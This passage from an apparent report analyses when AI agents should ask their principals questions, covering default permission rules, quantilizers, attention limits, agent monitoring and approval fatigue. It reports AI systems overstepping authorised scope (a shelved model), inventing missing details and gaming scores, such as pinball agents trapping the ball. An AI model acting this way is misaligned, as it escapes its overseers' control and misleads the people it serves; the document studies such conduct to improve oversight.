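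Asking is also less valuable when mistakes are easy to correct. In the same experiments, with the longest message limit, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions when its reply was final. When the user could correct the reply, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, with about the same correctness. The information-gain variant still asked 8.5 questions and received 1.7 corrections. An agent that drafts a letter can rely on corrections. The flood agent can rely on them for the wording of a notice about the roadworks, but not for felling the old trees.

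Ordinary reasoning models did not weigh these factors. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the same film questions and told it it could ask for clarification. Above low reasoning effort, it rarely asked, and more effort did not reliably improve its answers. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose its reply, not to check whether it had understood the request. They saw similar trends in other small models, though Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often avoided the problem by listing the answer for every reading, which the scoring did not penalise. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites earlier tests with similar results. One found that ten language models asked too few questions, increasingly so as conversations went on, and another found that agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

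Language models played all the users in the REVOIR experiments, working from a description of what each user wanted. To check the film task, people read 89 conversations and judged whether the final reply would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 cases, but on only 8 of the 18 replies that the simulated user had rejected. The check did not cover how real people answer clarifying questions. In another test, the simulated user declined to answer a fifth of the questions, with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", and REVOIR kept most of its advantage. A real user might also misunderstand a question or give a confident wrong answer.

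### When the answer may be wrong

If answers contain errors, asking is worth less, and there is a simple rule for when it still pays. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, derive it for an assistant that remembers a user's preferences and then reads a statement that contradicts them. The user may have changed their mind, or an attacker may have planted the statement in a document. The assistant can accept the change, reject it or ask. Let e be the chance that its best guess is wrong, ε the chance that the answer is wrong, and κ the cost of asking, measured so that one wrong decision costs 1. Guessing has an expected cost of e, and asking and then following the answer has an expected cost of κ + ε. The assistant should therefore ask when

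κ + ε < e

If the assistant's best guess is wrong 30 percent of the time, the answer to its question is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the penalty for asking is 0.05, the assistant should ask, because 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 is less than 0.30. If the guess is wrong only 12 percent of the time, it should not ask, because 0.15 is more than 0.12. For choices as hard as the controversial kidney cases, answers may be wrong at least one time in ten. If they are, an agent that is already 90 percent sure gains nothing by asking under this rule.

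The rule holds only if both kinds of mistake lose the same number of points. In question B above, the agent's guess about the road is wrong 10 percent of the time. If the principal's answer is also wrong 10 percent of the time, the rule counts against asking. But closing a road the principal needs loses 100 points, while keeping it open needlessly loses 20. Following the answer has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 2.8 points, compared with 0.1 × 100 = 10 points for guessing, so asking reduces the expected loss by 7.2 points.

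Hossain and colleagues also warn that readers can learn little from their proof about how accurate real answers are. They assume an error rate, and they define a genuine change of mind partly by what the user confirms, which is also the answer to the question. The assistant they built doesn't apply the rule. Instead, it asks when its uncertainty about what to do passes a fixed threshold, which they set to allow about one question in every twelve interactions.

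### Who estimates the stakes

An agent that chooses questions by their value needs to know how likely the principal is to object to something and how much they would mind. In REVOIR, the agent supplies both estimates itself. The same language model writes the guesses about the user, simulates the user's answers, drafts the reply and rates it. If it misjudges what matters, it will also misjudge which questions are worth asking.

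Suppose that diverting floodwater towards the next village would save the town 20 points, and that the principal would count the harm to the village as a loss of 1,000. If the agent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the principal would object, its best guess is still to divert the water, with an expected loss of 10 points from the harm. Asking would avoid that loss and takes away only 1 point, so the agent asks. If it puts the chance at 0.01 percent, asking is worth only 0.1 points, so it diverts the water without asking. The agent calculates correctly in both cases, but the principal does object, and in the second case they lose 1,000 points because of an error in a probability they never saw.

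It's worse if the agent does not think of the village at all, and none of its five guesses about the principal mentions the people downstream. Every simulated principal then gives the same answer about diversion, so the agent calculates that asking has zero value. This is an example of Yudkowsky's worry about what the agent fails to flag. An agent that asks whichever question splits the plans most evenly would have been as likely to ask about diversion as about brick, as long as diversion was on its list of features. Choosing questions by value produces better questions when the agent's estimates are good, but it also gives bad estimates more influence over what the agent asks.

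REVOIR's results are weak evidence that an agent can estimate stakes well. In the kitchen, every preference counted equally towards the score, so an allergy would have mattered no more than the order of serving drinks. On the film questions, the model rated its drafts by criteria much like those the final judge used. The test with an inattentive user added errors to the answers but not to the model's idea of a good result.

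Minimax regret avoids part of the problem, because the agent cannot dismiss a possible loss by calling it unlikely. If diversion could lose 1,000 points within the bounds, that loss counts in full until an answer rules it out. But someone has to set the bounds and list the rewards, and Regan and Boutilier built their test problems so that the true rewards always lay within the bounds. A principal could set the bounds for some matters in advance, for example by telling the agent to treat any harm outside the town as potentially very severe. That would take some of the attention the questions were supposed to save, and would cover only the matters the principal thought to mention.

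Assistance games also depend on the agent's estimates. The robot is designed to seek the right answer, so it would not make these errors deliberately; whether a real agent might gain by steering the answers is a separate problem. But the model assumes that the human knows the robot's starting probabilities. In the version in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), either player can work out what the robot believes after each move, so a human could notice that the robot had discounted the village and act to correct it. The principal who gave the flood order sees only the questions. If none of them mentions diversion, the principal cannot tell whether the agent has ruled it out, thinks they wouldn't mind, or has never considered the village.

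## What happens to matters nobody asked about

A default rule covers every feature that the agent didn't ask about, and the choice of default can matter more than the answers to the questions it did ask. A permissive default leaves those features to the agent, while a restrictive one forbids the agent to change them. For example, if an agent deciding where to send floodwater never asks about the next village downstream, the default determines whether it may send the water there.

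### Starting from every plan or from one

Under a permissive default, the earlier count holds, and five answers leave 128 of the 4,096 flood plans open.

Under a restrictive default, the agent starts with a single plan in which every feature has a preset value. The plan might be to restore a wetland on the town's own land over five years, using the town's staff, and to leave the road, the houses and the trees alone. If the principal allows the agent to fell the trees, there are two possible plans, because the agent can either keep them or fell them. Each further permission can double the number of plans, so five permissions allow at most 2⁵ = 32. A refusal adds none, so three permissions and two refusals allow at most 8.

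| Features | Answers | Open plans, permissive default | Open plans, restrictive default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 128 | At most 32 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | At most 256 |
| 40 | 5 | About 34 billion | At most 32 |

An agent that sees 40 features has far more discretion than one that sees 12 if the default is permissive, but no more if it is restrictive. The counting argument that questions leave more discretion to more able agents therefore holds only under a permissive default. A restrictive default has the same effect as the general rule "leave everything else as it is".

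With eight answers, the restrictive default can leave more plans open than the permissive one, 256 compared with 16. But the 256 plans depart from the preset plan only in ways the principal has allowed, while the 16 differ in four features nobody discussed. Suppose the agent makes every change nobody asked about, and the principal has an independent 10 percent chance of rejecting each one. With seven such changes, the chance that the principal accepts them all is 0.9⁷, or 48 percent. With 35, it is 2.5 percent.

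A restrictive default also has drawbacks. The town in the example waits five years for its wetland and may flood in the meantime, even if the principal would gladly have allowed faster work. Someone also has to choose the preset plan. "Unchanged" has an obvious meaning for the road and the trees, but not for the facing of a pumping station that hasn't been built.

Designers of agent software use both defaults. *SkillGuard* (2026) describes a permission system for "skills", add-ons that extend what an agent can do. The system can ask the user to confirm a risky operation, but in the evaluation it asked for no confirmations and allowed every operation that no rule denied. The results are therefore a lower bound on how well the system could protect users.

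### A robot that changes only what it may

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) presents a planning method built on a restrictive default. In its example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of a building as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet, which the robot would dirty. Another route leads past some boxes and through a closed door. The robot could save time on that route by moving one of two boxes, but a box may contain something fragile. Only the user knows what is in the boxes.

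The robot sorts the building's features into three groups. It may change free features, such as its own position and the switch. It must never change locked features, such as a vase the user has told it not to knock over. The features the user has not mentioned (the carpet, the boxes and the closed doors) are unknown, and the robot treats them as locked until the user says otherwise.

A policy is a plan that covers every situation the robot might reach. The safely-optimal policy is the best one that never changes a locked or unknown feature. Zhang and colleagues find it by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum under constraints. The program calculates how often the robot should take each action in each situation, and sets that frequency to zero wherever a locked or unknown feature has changed.

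To find a better policy, the robot can ask for permissions, but only some of them could help. An unknown feature is relevant if, for some set of permissions, the best policy would change it. The robot finds these features step by step:

1. It plans as if it could change everything. The best route crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. It plans again with the carpet locked. The best route now moves the first box and opens the door, so both of these are relevant.
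3. It locks further combinations of the features it has found, and stops when no combination reveals a new one.

The method identifies the second box as relevant in the third step. It never identifies a third box or an outside door as relevant, because no answer would make changing them worthwhile. The four relevant features have 16 combinations, but the method skips 11 because it has already found the best policy for them.

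The user might still not want to answer four questions, so Zhang and colleagues let the robot interrupt once, to ask about at most k features. It chooses them by minimax regret, which here compares questions instead of plans. For each possible question, the robot calculates the most it could lose by asking that question instead of one about k other features, across all the possibilities for what the user will allow. It then asks the question with the smallest worst-case loss.

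Suppose k is 2 and the carpet route takes 6 minutes. Going through the door takes 8 minutes if the robot moves the first box, 9 if it moves the second and 12 if it walks around both. A long detour that changes nothing takes 20.

| The robot asks about | Worst case: the user would allow only | Best possible time | Robot's time | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | First box and door | 8 | 12 | 4 |
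| Carpet and first box | First box and door | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| First box and door | Carpet | 6 | 20 | 14 |

The other three pairs have a regret of 12 or 14, so the robot asks about the carpet and the door. Permission to move a box is useless unless the robot may also open the door.

In their experiments, a robot crossed a grid of 36 cells to reach a switch. The researchers scattered ten carpets at random in each of 1,500 trials and set a lower penalty for crossing carpeted cells, so that the robot had an incentive to walk on them. One path without carpets always led to the switch. The method and an exhaustive search both found a best question every time, but the exhaustive search became much slower as k, the number of carpets the robot could ask about, grew. A greedy shortcut, which starts with the features that a single very good route would change, worked well for small k but then fell behind.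 It fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions did well.

These problems are small and artificial, and the simulated user always answered correctly. But whatever the size of the problem, the robot treats unknown features as locked, so a badly chosen question may send it on a long detour but never leads it to dirty a carpet without permission. Under a permissive default, the flood agent that overlooked the village would have diverted the water.

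### When no safe plan is known

The robot in these experiments always had a safe path to fall back on. But if the town owned no land by the river, every flood defence would need at least one permission. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers this harder case. It also requires the robot to reach its goal, because otherwise the robot could avoid changing anything by staying still. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it has enough permissions for some route or enough refusals to prove that no safe route exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the user that it cannot do the job safely.

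The robot starts with a probability that the user will allow each change, and it tries to keep the average number of questions low. In one example, with a door, a carpet and a box standing in for features 1, 2 and 3, the robot has two routes. Both change the door, one also changes the carpet, and the other also changes the box. The user will allow a change to the door with probability 0.5, and to the carpet and the box with probability 0.6 each.

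The best first question is about the door. A refusal blocks both routes, so the robot stops after one question. If the user allows the door, the robot asks about the carpet, and it needs to ask about the box only if the user refuses the carpet. The average number of questions is

1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4 × 1) = 1.7

It seems just as sensible to pick the route most likely to be allowed and ask first about the feature on it that the user is most likely to permit. That means starting with the carpet. If the user allows it, the door settles the matter, for two questions in all. If the user refuses it, the robot asks about the box. A second refusal ends the search after two questions, while permission means that the robot must still ask about the door, which makes three. The average is

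0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2) = 2.24

Asking about the door first is not always best. Zhang and colleagues also consider a user who allows the door with probability 0.9 but the carpet and the box with probability only 0.1 each. Starting with the door takes 1 + 0.9 × (1 + 0.9) = 2.71 questions on average. Starting with the carpet, and asking about the box if the carpet is refused, takes 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3) = 2.09. The second order takes fewer questions because there is probably no safe route, and asking about the carpet and the box is, on average, the quickest way to prove that.

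Two proposed rules for choosing the next question count progress towards both possible endings. On grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both rules came close to the smallest possible average number of questions. Calculating the exact optimum with 14 carpets took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than either rule needed.

### Other rules for the remaining choice

Even a restrictive default leaves up to 32 flood plans after five permissions, so the agent still needs a way to choose among them. The robot takes the fastest permitted route. That is reasonable if the user cares only about speed once the carpets and boxes are safe, but a principal may care about things that the agent's measure of success leaves out.

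An agent could refuse to act until only one plan remains. It would have no discretion to misuse, but the town would have no flood defences, even if the principal would have accepted any of the 32 plans. The robot in the 2020 paper refuses only after it has proved that every route needs something the user has forbidden.

An agent could also prefer reversible plans. Zhang and colleagues suggest "revertible" features, such as a door, which the robot may change if it restores them before it finishes. When they added such features, the robot asked whether it could open the door and dirty the carpet. It did not ask whether it could leave the door open, since closing it took only one extra step. In the flood order, an agent following this rule would prefer closing the road to felling the trees. But restoring a feature does not always undo the consequences, since a cat can escape while the door is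 open.

Customary practice is another guide. If most engineers would leave the trees standing, so would the agent. This keeps it away from plans nobody would expect, but also from better plans that people have not thought of.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a compromise between following custom and picking the plan with the highest score. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, summarises her proposal. The agent starts from a base distribution, such as the plans people would make, weighted by how likely they are to make them. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the plans by its own score, keeps the top 10 percent by weight, and draws one at random according to those weights.

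The quantilizer makes no plan more than ten times as likely as it is in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. Suppose one in every 1,000 plans by human engineers does 1,000 points of harm that the agent's score doesn't count, and the others do none. The engineers' plans do 1 point of harm on average, and the quantilizer's do at most 10. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring plan might choose the harmful one every time and do 1,000 points of harm. Selecting by score shifts the quantilizer's choice from the base distribution by at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

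The guarantee is weak if the base distribution puts much of its weight on unacceptable plans. If the agent gave all 128 open flood plans equal weight and nobody had asked about demolition or diversion, three-quarters of the weight would be on unacceptable plans. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If an agent draws each step separately, for example, the factor of ten can apply each time, so a harmful three-step sequence can become 1,000 times as likely.

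Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when a quantilizer, which is a compromise between imitating people and maximising the score, is better than either. He assumes that ordinary human behaviour does only limited harm, on average, as measured by the considerations the agent's score leaves out. If those considerations can make a plan much worse than its score but only slightly better, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee. If they can make it much better but only slightly worse, the best guarantee comes from either imitating people or maximising the score. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

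Carey also trained agents on three computer games in which the stated score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a virtual pinball player could earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximising agents exploited the score in all three games, and the quantilizers outperformed them. One quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation in a game about a hopping figure, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only one where the theory predicted an advantage. The trained agents only approximated true quantilizers, so these results are better evidence about the difficulty of building one than about Taylor's mathematics.

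### What a restrictive default takes for granted

A restrictive default protects only the features on the agent's list. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot has such a list and that the user understands it. A robot with no feature for "fragile thing under the carpet" may crush the thing without registering any change. Someone has to decide which changes count, because the list cannot include everything. Every action uses electricity or moves some air, so an agent forbidden to change anything could not act.

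*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows how such a list can fall short. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned tasks. One group of 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five of the 18 actions fit none of these four kinds and ran automatically. All five were part of the assigned tasks, but only because Yan had scripted the day that way. In a separate test, Yan used a language model to sort real software tools into categories of action. A "never" rule for a category would have missed 14 percent of the tools that belonged to it, because the model had put them in other categories.

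The agent also requests only the permissions it wants. A feature counts as relevant if changing it would improve a plan by the agent's own measure, so the robot never asks about a change that only the user would welcome. There are 792 ways for the flood agent to choose five of the twelve features to ask about, and the principal sees only the five it chose. Leaving a question out does less harm than under a permissive default, because the feature stays as it is, but the agent still decides which parts of the plan to ask about changing.

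A refusal barely hinders the agent, while a careless yes lets it pursue new plans. Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set. In this group, the assistant then carried out 148 actions beyond its tasks, 133 of which participants had personally approved. Some approvals may have been sensible. All 31 people the assistant asked let it call the airport to confirm a flight, and nobody in the simulation had real money or private messages at stake. Still, a majority also approved travel insurance they had not requested, and a restrictive default offers no protection once the principal says yes.

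Finally, the agent must follow the default. Zhang and colleagues build the default into their robot's planner, so the robot cannot break it. A language-model agent, however, may receive it only as an instruction. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* and Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*.

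Software outside the agent can enforce the default by blocking actions that the principal has not allowed. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of such systems, found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it. The designers mostly had in mind an agent that makes mistakes or follows instructions an attacker has planted. In all but one of the systems, they assumed that the agent and the company providing it are benign.

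## What limited attention does to the number and quality of answers

The flood order example assumes that the principal can answer five questions, thinks about each answer, and gives it before the agent needs it. In practice, a person can answer only so many questions, can think hard about only some of them, and may be asleep or in a meeting when an agent asks. Relaxing one of these limits usually tightens another, because answering more questions in an hour leaves less time for each, and taking care over one answer keeps the other agents waiting.

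### Thirty thousand agents

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, puts the number at over 30,000. If each of 30,000 agents asked one question an hour and a person needed a minute to answer it, each hour's questions would take 500 hours to answer, so 500 people would have to answer without pause. If the agents ran day and night, answering them would take 2,100 people working 40-hour weeks.

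A minute is enough to answer "brick or concrete?" but not to decide whether to send floodwater towards the next village. If each question took ten minutes, 5,000 people would have to be answering at any one time. With 100 people answering, each agent could ask a one-minute question every five hours, or a ten-minute question about every two days.

Anthropic relies mostly on software to watch its agents. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. With 30,000 agents, that is about one case a week for every 600 agents. These are checks for misbehaviour, and the figures exclude any questions the agents ask the staff they work for.

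If each answer takes a minute, someone with ten agents that each ask one question an hour spends only ten minutes of the hour answering, but is interrupted every six minutes on average.

### When several agents share one person

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how agents should divide up one person's attention. In the model, the person delegates several tasks, each to its own agent, and every task lacks one piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time for a purchase. That information may be in old records, or only the person may know it.

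In each period of time, an agent can search the records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. It can also send the person a question, keep searching or working, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The person is available in each period with a fixed probability and answers at most one question at a time. A central program directs all the agents and decides whose question the person answers next. It tries to minimise the total penalty for delay, searches, interruptions to the person, and the time the person spends answering. Delay counts for more on urgent tasks.

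Each failed search makes it less likely that the records hold the answer at all. If they hold it with probability p, and one search finds an answer that is there with probability α, then after k failures the next search succeeds with probability

p α (1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p (1 − α)ᵏ)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30 percent chance of success, the second 21 percent and the third 14 percent, so at some point the agent should give up and ask. If each period of delay is a loss of 1 unit, an agent with nothing else to do should ask immediately when the interruption is a loss of up to 1.5 units. It should ask after one failed search if the interruption is a loss of 3 units, and after three failed searches if the loss is 8 units.

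An agent with other work to do may do better to ask sooner, even though it is in less of a hurry for the answer. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a single search shows whether the records hold the answer, which they do half the time, and the person is available in half of all periods. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the person has to answer half the time. An agent with one period of other work left should ask immediately. If the person is available, they answer while the agent works. If not, the agent then searches, and withdraws the question if the search succeeds. The person therefore has to answer with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

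The busy agent asks more because it can keep working while it waits for an answer, whereas a search would take time from its work. The flood agent should likewise ask "wall or wetland?" while it is still surveying the river, rather than after it has run out of other things to do. The result depends on the option to withdraw the question, because an agent that could not search after asking would do best to search first. Allowing withdrawal lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 in this example, even though the person answers more often. Wang and colleagues conclude that how rarely an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses human attention.

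### Why each agent cannot rank its own question

Wang and colleagues prove that if each agent scores the urgency of its own question and the person answers the highest score first, no scoring rule always gives the right order. Their proof uses three tasks whose agents have no other work. Task A incurs a penalty of 4 units for each period of delay, and there is a 75 percent chance that its answer is in the records. For task B, the penalty is 1 unit and the chance is 10 percent. For task C, the penalty is half a unit, and only the person knows the answer. The person is always available, and one search shows whether the records contain the answer.

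| Tasks waiting | Total cost if the person answers A first | Total cost if the person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

When only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A, the urgent one, while B's agent searches. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the person free to answer C. If they answered A first, B and C would probably both still need answers from them.

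A and B are the same in both rows, but A should rank above B in the first and below it in the second. A score computed from each task alone can't produce both orders. Even honest and accurate agents would therefore get the order wrong in some cases if each judged only its own question, so a person or program has to look at the whole queue.

Calculating the best decision for a whole queue quickly becomes impractical, because the number of possible situations multiplies with every added task. Wang and colleagues propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It calculates the lowest possible cost Vᵢ for each task with a person to itself, and the lowest possible cost Vᵢⱼ for each pair of tasks that share one person. The difference Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ is what the two tasks cost each other by sharing. If the person is available half the time and two tasks with delay costs of 4 and 1 can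 only wait for answers, the less urgent one waits two extra periods on average, so the difference is 2. The policy estimates the cost of any situation as

sum of Vᵢ over all tasks + sum of (Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ) over all pairs

and takes whichever step has the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. Then it looks at what happened and repeats the calculation.

Wang and colleagues compared it with other rules on 864 artificial sets of three or four tasks, small enough for a computer to find the optimum.

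| Rule | Average cost above the optimum | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% | – |
| Same method, ignoring the cost of sharing | 1.24% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Work until stuck, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |

The pairwise policy was never more than 1.87 percent above the optimum. For these small sets, a version that ignored sharing did nearly as well, so most of the policy's advantage over the simple rules came from weighing searches against questions. Accounting for sharing matters more in longer queues. With 48 tasks, it saved 12.1 percent on average and spared the person about five answers, because the agents searched more and left the person free for others.

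In a smaller test, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol carried out purchasing tasks in groups of four, and each rule in turn determined when to ask. The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in every setting, although it tied with always asking when the person was always available and searches were expensive. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, its average cost was 11.2 percent lower than when the cost of sharing was ignored. That average is from only ten groups of tasks, and the saving varied widely between them.

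The model assumes that every answer is correct, and in the test with gpt-6.1-sol a script played the person. Answering one agent therefore takes time away from the other agents but doesn't affect them in any other way. If people get less careful as questions pile up, each extra question also makes later answers worse, and an answer that is wrong one time in ten carries only about half the information of a reliable one. Asking early would then be less attractive than it is in the model, since a question the records could have settled may leave the person less careful when answering a harder one.

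### Where extra questions stop helping

Asking too many questions can also hurt an agent's own performance. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, tested this with simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. An agent received a vague request and had to use tools, for example to change an order. After each tool call, a separate language model, the clarifier, looked at the result and could ask a simulated customer a question. The researchers varied how many questions the clarifier could ask.

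Without questions, the agent completed about 15 percent of the tasks. Two questions did not improve success, and most of the gain came as the budget rose from 6 to 16. At a moderate budget the agent completed over 21 percent, and beyond that its success rate levelled off or fell, most clearly on the airline tasks. Deng and colleagues think surplus exchanges clutter the conversation and distract the agent from what matters.

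The customer was simulated, so fatigue cannot explain the decline. With real people, any loss of patience would add to it. The exact peak is uncertain because the test had only 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, and a single airline task moves the average by a percentage point. The agent was also weak, completing only 18 percent of the tasks even when it received the customer's full wishes at the start. It did better than that with a moderate number of questions, so the gain can't come only from learning the missing facts. Chance may explain part of the gain, or the agent may cope better with facts that arrive a few at a time, as Deng and colleagues suggest for the airline tasks.

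They also trained a small clarifier to ask better questions. It earned a reward when the customer's answer raised the model's probability for the customer's true goal and nothing for staying silent, so silence was better than a distracting question. Before training, the clarifier asked 4.2 questions per task and the agent completed 14.9 percent of tasks, slightly fewer than with no questions. After training, it asked 1.3 questions per task and the agent completed 17.8 percent. Across five different agents, the trained clarifier raised average success from 23.6 to 27.3 percent with 1.2 questions per task. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most, rising from 33.3 to 39.7 percent with fewer than one question per task. For routine tasks like these, choosing one good question helped more than tripling the number of questions.

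The value of an answer also depends on which information is missing and how far the agent has got when the answer arrives, according to 2026 work by Anmol Gulati and others that Wang and colleagues cite. An answer is worth little if the agent has already done the work it concerns and can't easily undo it.

### How often agents ask in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best published figures on real use. It covers Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

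About half of the times Claude Code stopped, it did so to clarify what the user wanted. In 35 percent of cases it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13 percent it asked about a vague or incomplete request. The other common reasons were to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21 percent), to get passwords or other access (12 percent), and to request approval (11 percent).

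People changed how they supervised Claude Code as they gained experience. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Over a similar span, users went from interrupting the agent in 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent. (A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible for someone running one agent, but a person running ten cannot watch them all and may interrupt too late to prevent damage.

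People also paid less attention to harder work. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of the actions on very simple tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Claude classified all these records, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented the company from reading them to check the classifications. The company also cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments. In these figures, agents ask more when tasks are harder, but the figures don't measure whether they ask about the right things.

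Chat assistants without tools seem to ask much less. In *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on six behaviours they considered important for keeping people in control of their own decisions. These were asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries.

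For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and scored them for quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 groups by similarity, and used the most typical message from each group. OpenAI's o3 then graded the models' replies, starting at ten and deducting points for each fault on a fixed list. In the test of clarifying questions, every message left out something crucial, and a model lost points if it guessed instead of asking.

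The average score for asking was 12.8 percent, and 12 of the 20 models scored below 10 percent. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 was far ahead at 66.9 percent, but its score dropped with almost any addition to the user's message, even a word limit. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. But more capable models don't necessarily ask more. In the REVOIR experiments, GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked for clarification of ambiguous film questions when its reasoning effort was set above low.

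A low score is not always a fault, since an experienced user may know their message is ambiguous and still prefer a quick best guess, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. Their test credits the model for asking and deducts nothing for the user's time, so it cannot show whether a question was worth the interruption. The low scores are still evidence that those models often guessed when a message lacked something important.

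The value manipulation test measured how models handled preferences that users had already stated. The imaginary users had odd priorities, such as a preference for numbers that read the same backwards, and had to choose between their priority and an ordinary benefit such as more money. Models scored higher if they helped with the odd priority than if they steered the user towards the ordinary benefit. The average score was 41.6 percent. Meta's models scored highest, at 56.2 percent, and Anthropic's scored lowest, at 23.3 percent.

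The model that asked most was one of Anthropic's, but as a group Anthropic's models followed unusual wishes least. A model can ask a good question and then give the answer too little weight. If the principal in the flood order says that the old trees matter more to them than money, the agent still has to plan accordingly for that answer to reduce its discretion.

The grading deserves some caution. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the replies, and o3's agreement with their average was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual people agreed less with the average of the others, at 0.32. The researchers also read replies from the value manipulation test themselves and thought the models generally accepted the users' strange priorities, despite the middling scores.

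### Approvals that carry little information

The question people answer most often is whether the agent may do something. By default, Claude Code used to ask before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company says that people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they approve, which it calls approval fatigue.

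A perfectly attentive user would accept 93 percent of requests if 93 percent were harmless, so the acceptance rate alone does not prove carelessness. A better measure is how often people accept a request they should refuse, which Anthropic tested on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that human review caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, so about 910 testers let theirs through.

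A rough calculation shows how little such a "yes" is worth. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, and that people approve 86.4 percent of dangerous commands and 93 percent of safe ones. After a "yes", the chance that the command is dangerous is

(0.01 × 0.864) / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.93) = 0.93 percent

The chance that a command was dangerous was 1 percent before anyone reviewed it. If people refused 89 percent of dangerous commands instead, a "yes" would lower that chance to 0.12 percent. The calculation combines figures from two groups of people, so it is only an illustration, but no plausible adjustment would make approvals like these strong evidence that a command is safe.

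The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a dangerous command could not destroy anything of theirs, and people may be more careful with their own files. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which should have made them more attentive. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison. It ran the test to support "auto mode", in which software decides on most requests in the user's place, and it reports that auto mode caught 89 percent of the dangerous commands. Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe, but he notes that auto mode still misses 11 percent and asks for more independent confirmation.

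Auto mode became the default on most Claude Code plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, which promotes the product, says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. People who get fewer requests could give each one more thought, but Anthropic has not published a test of whether they do.

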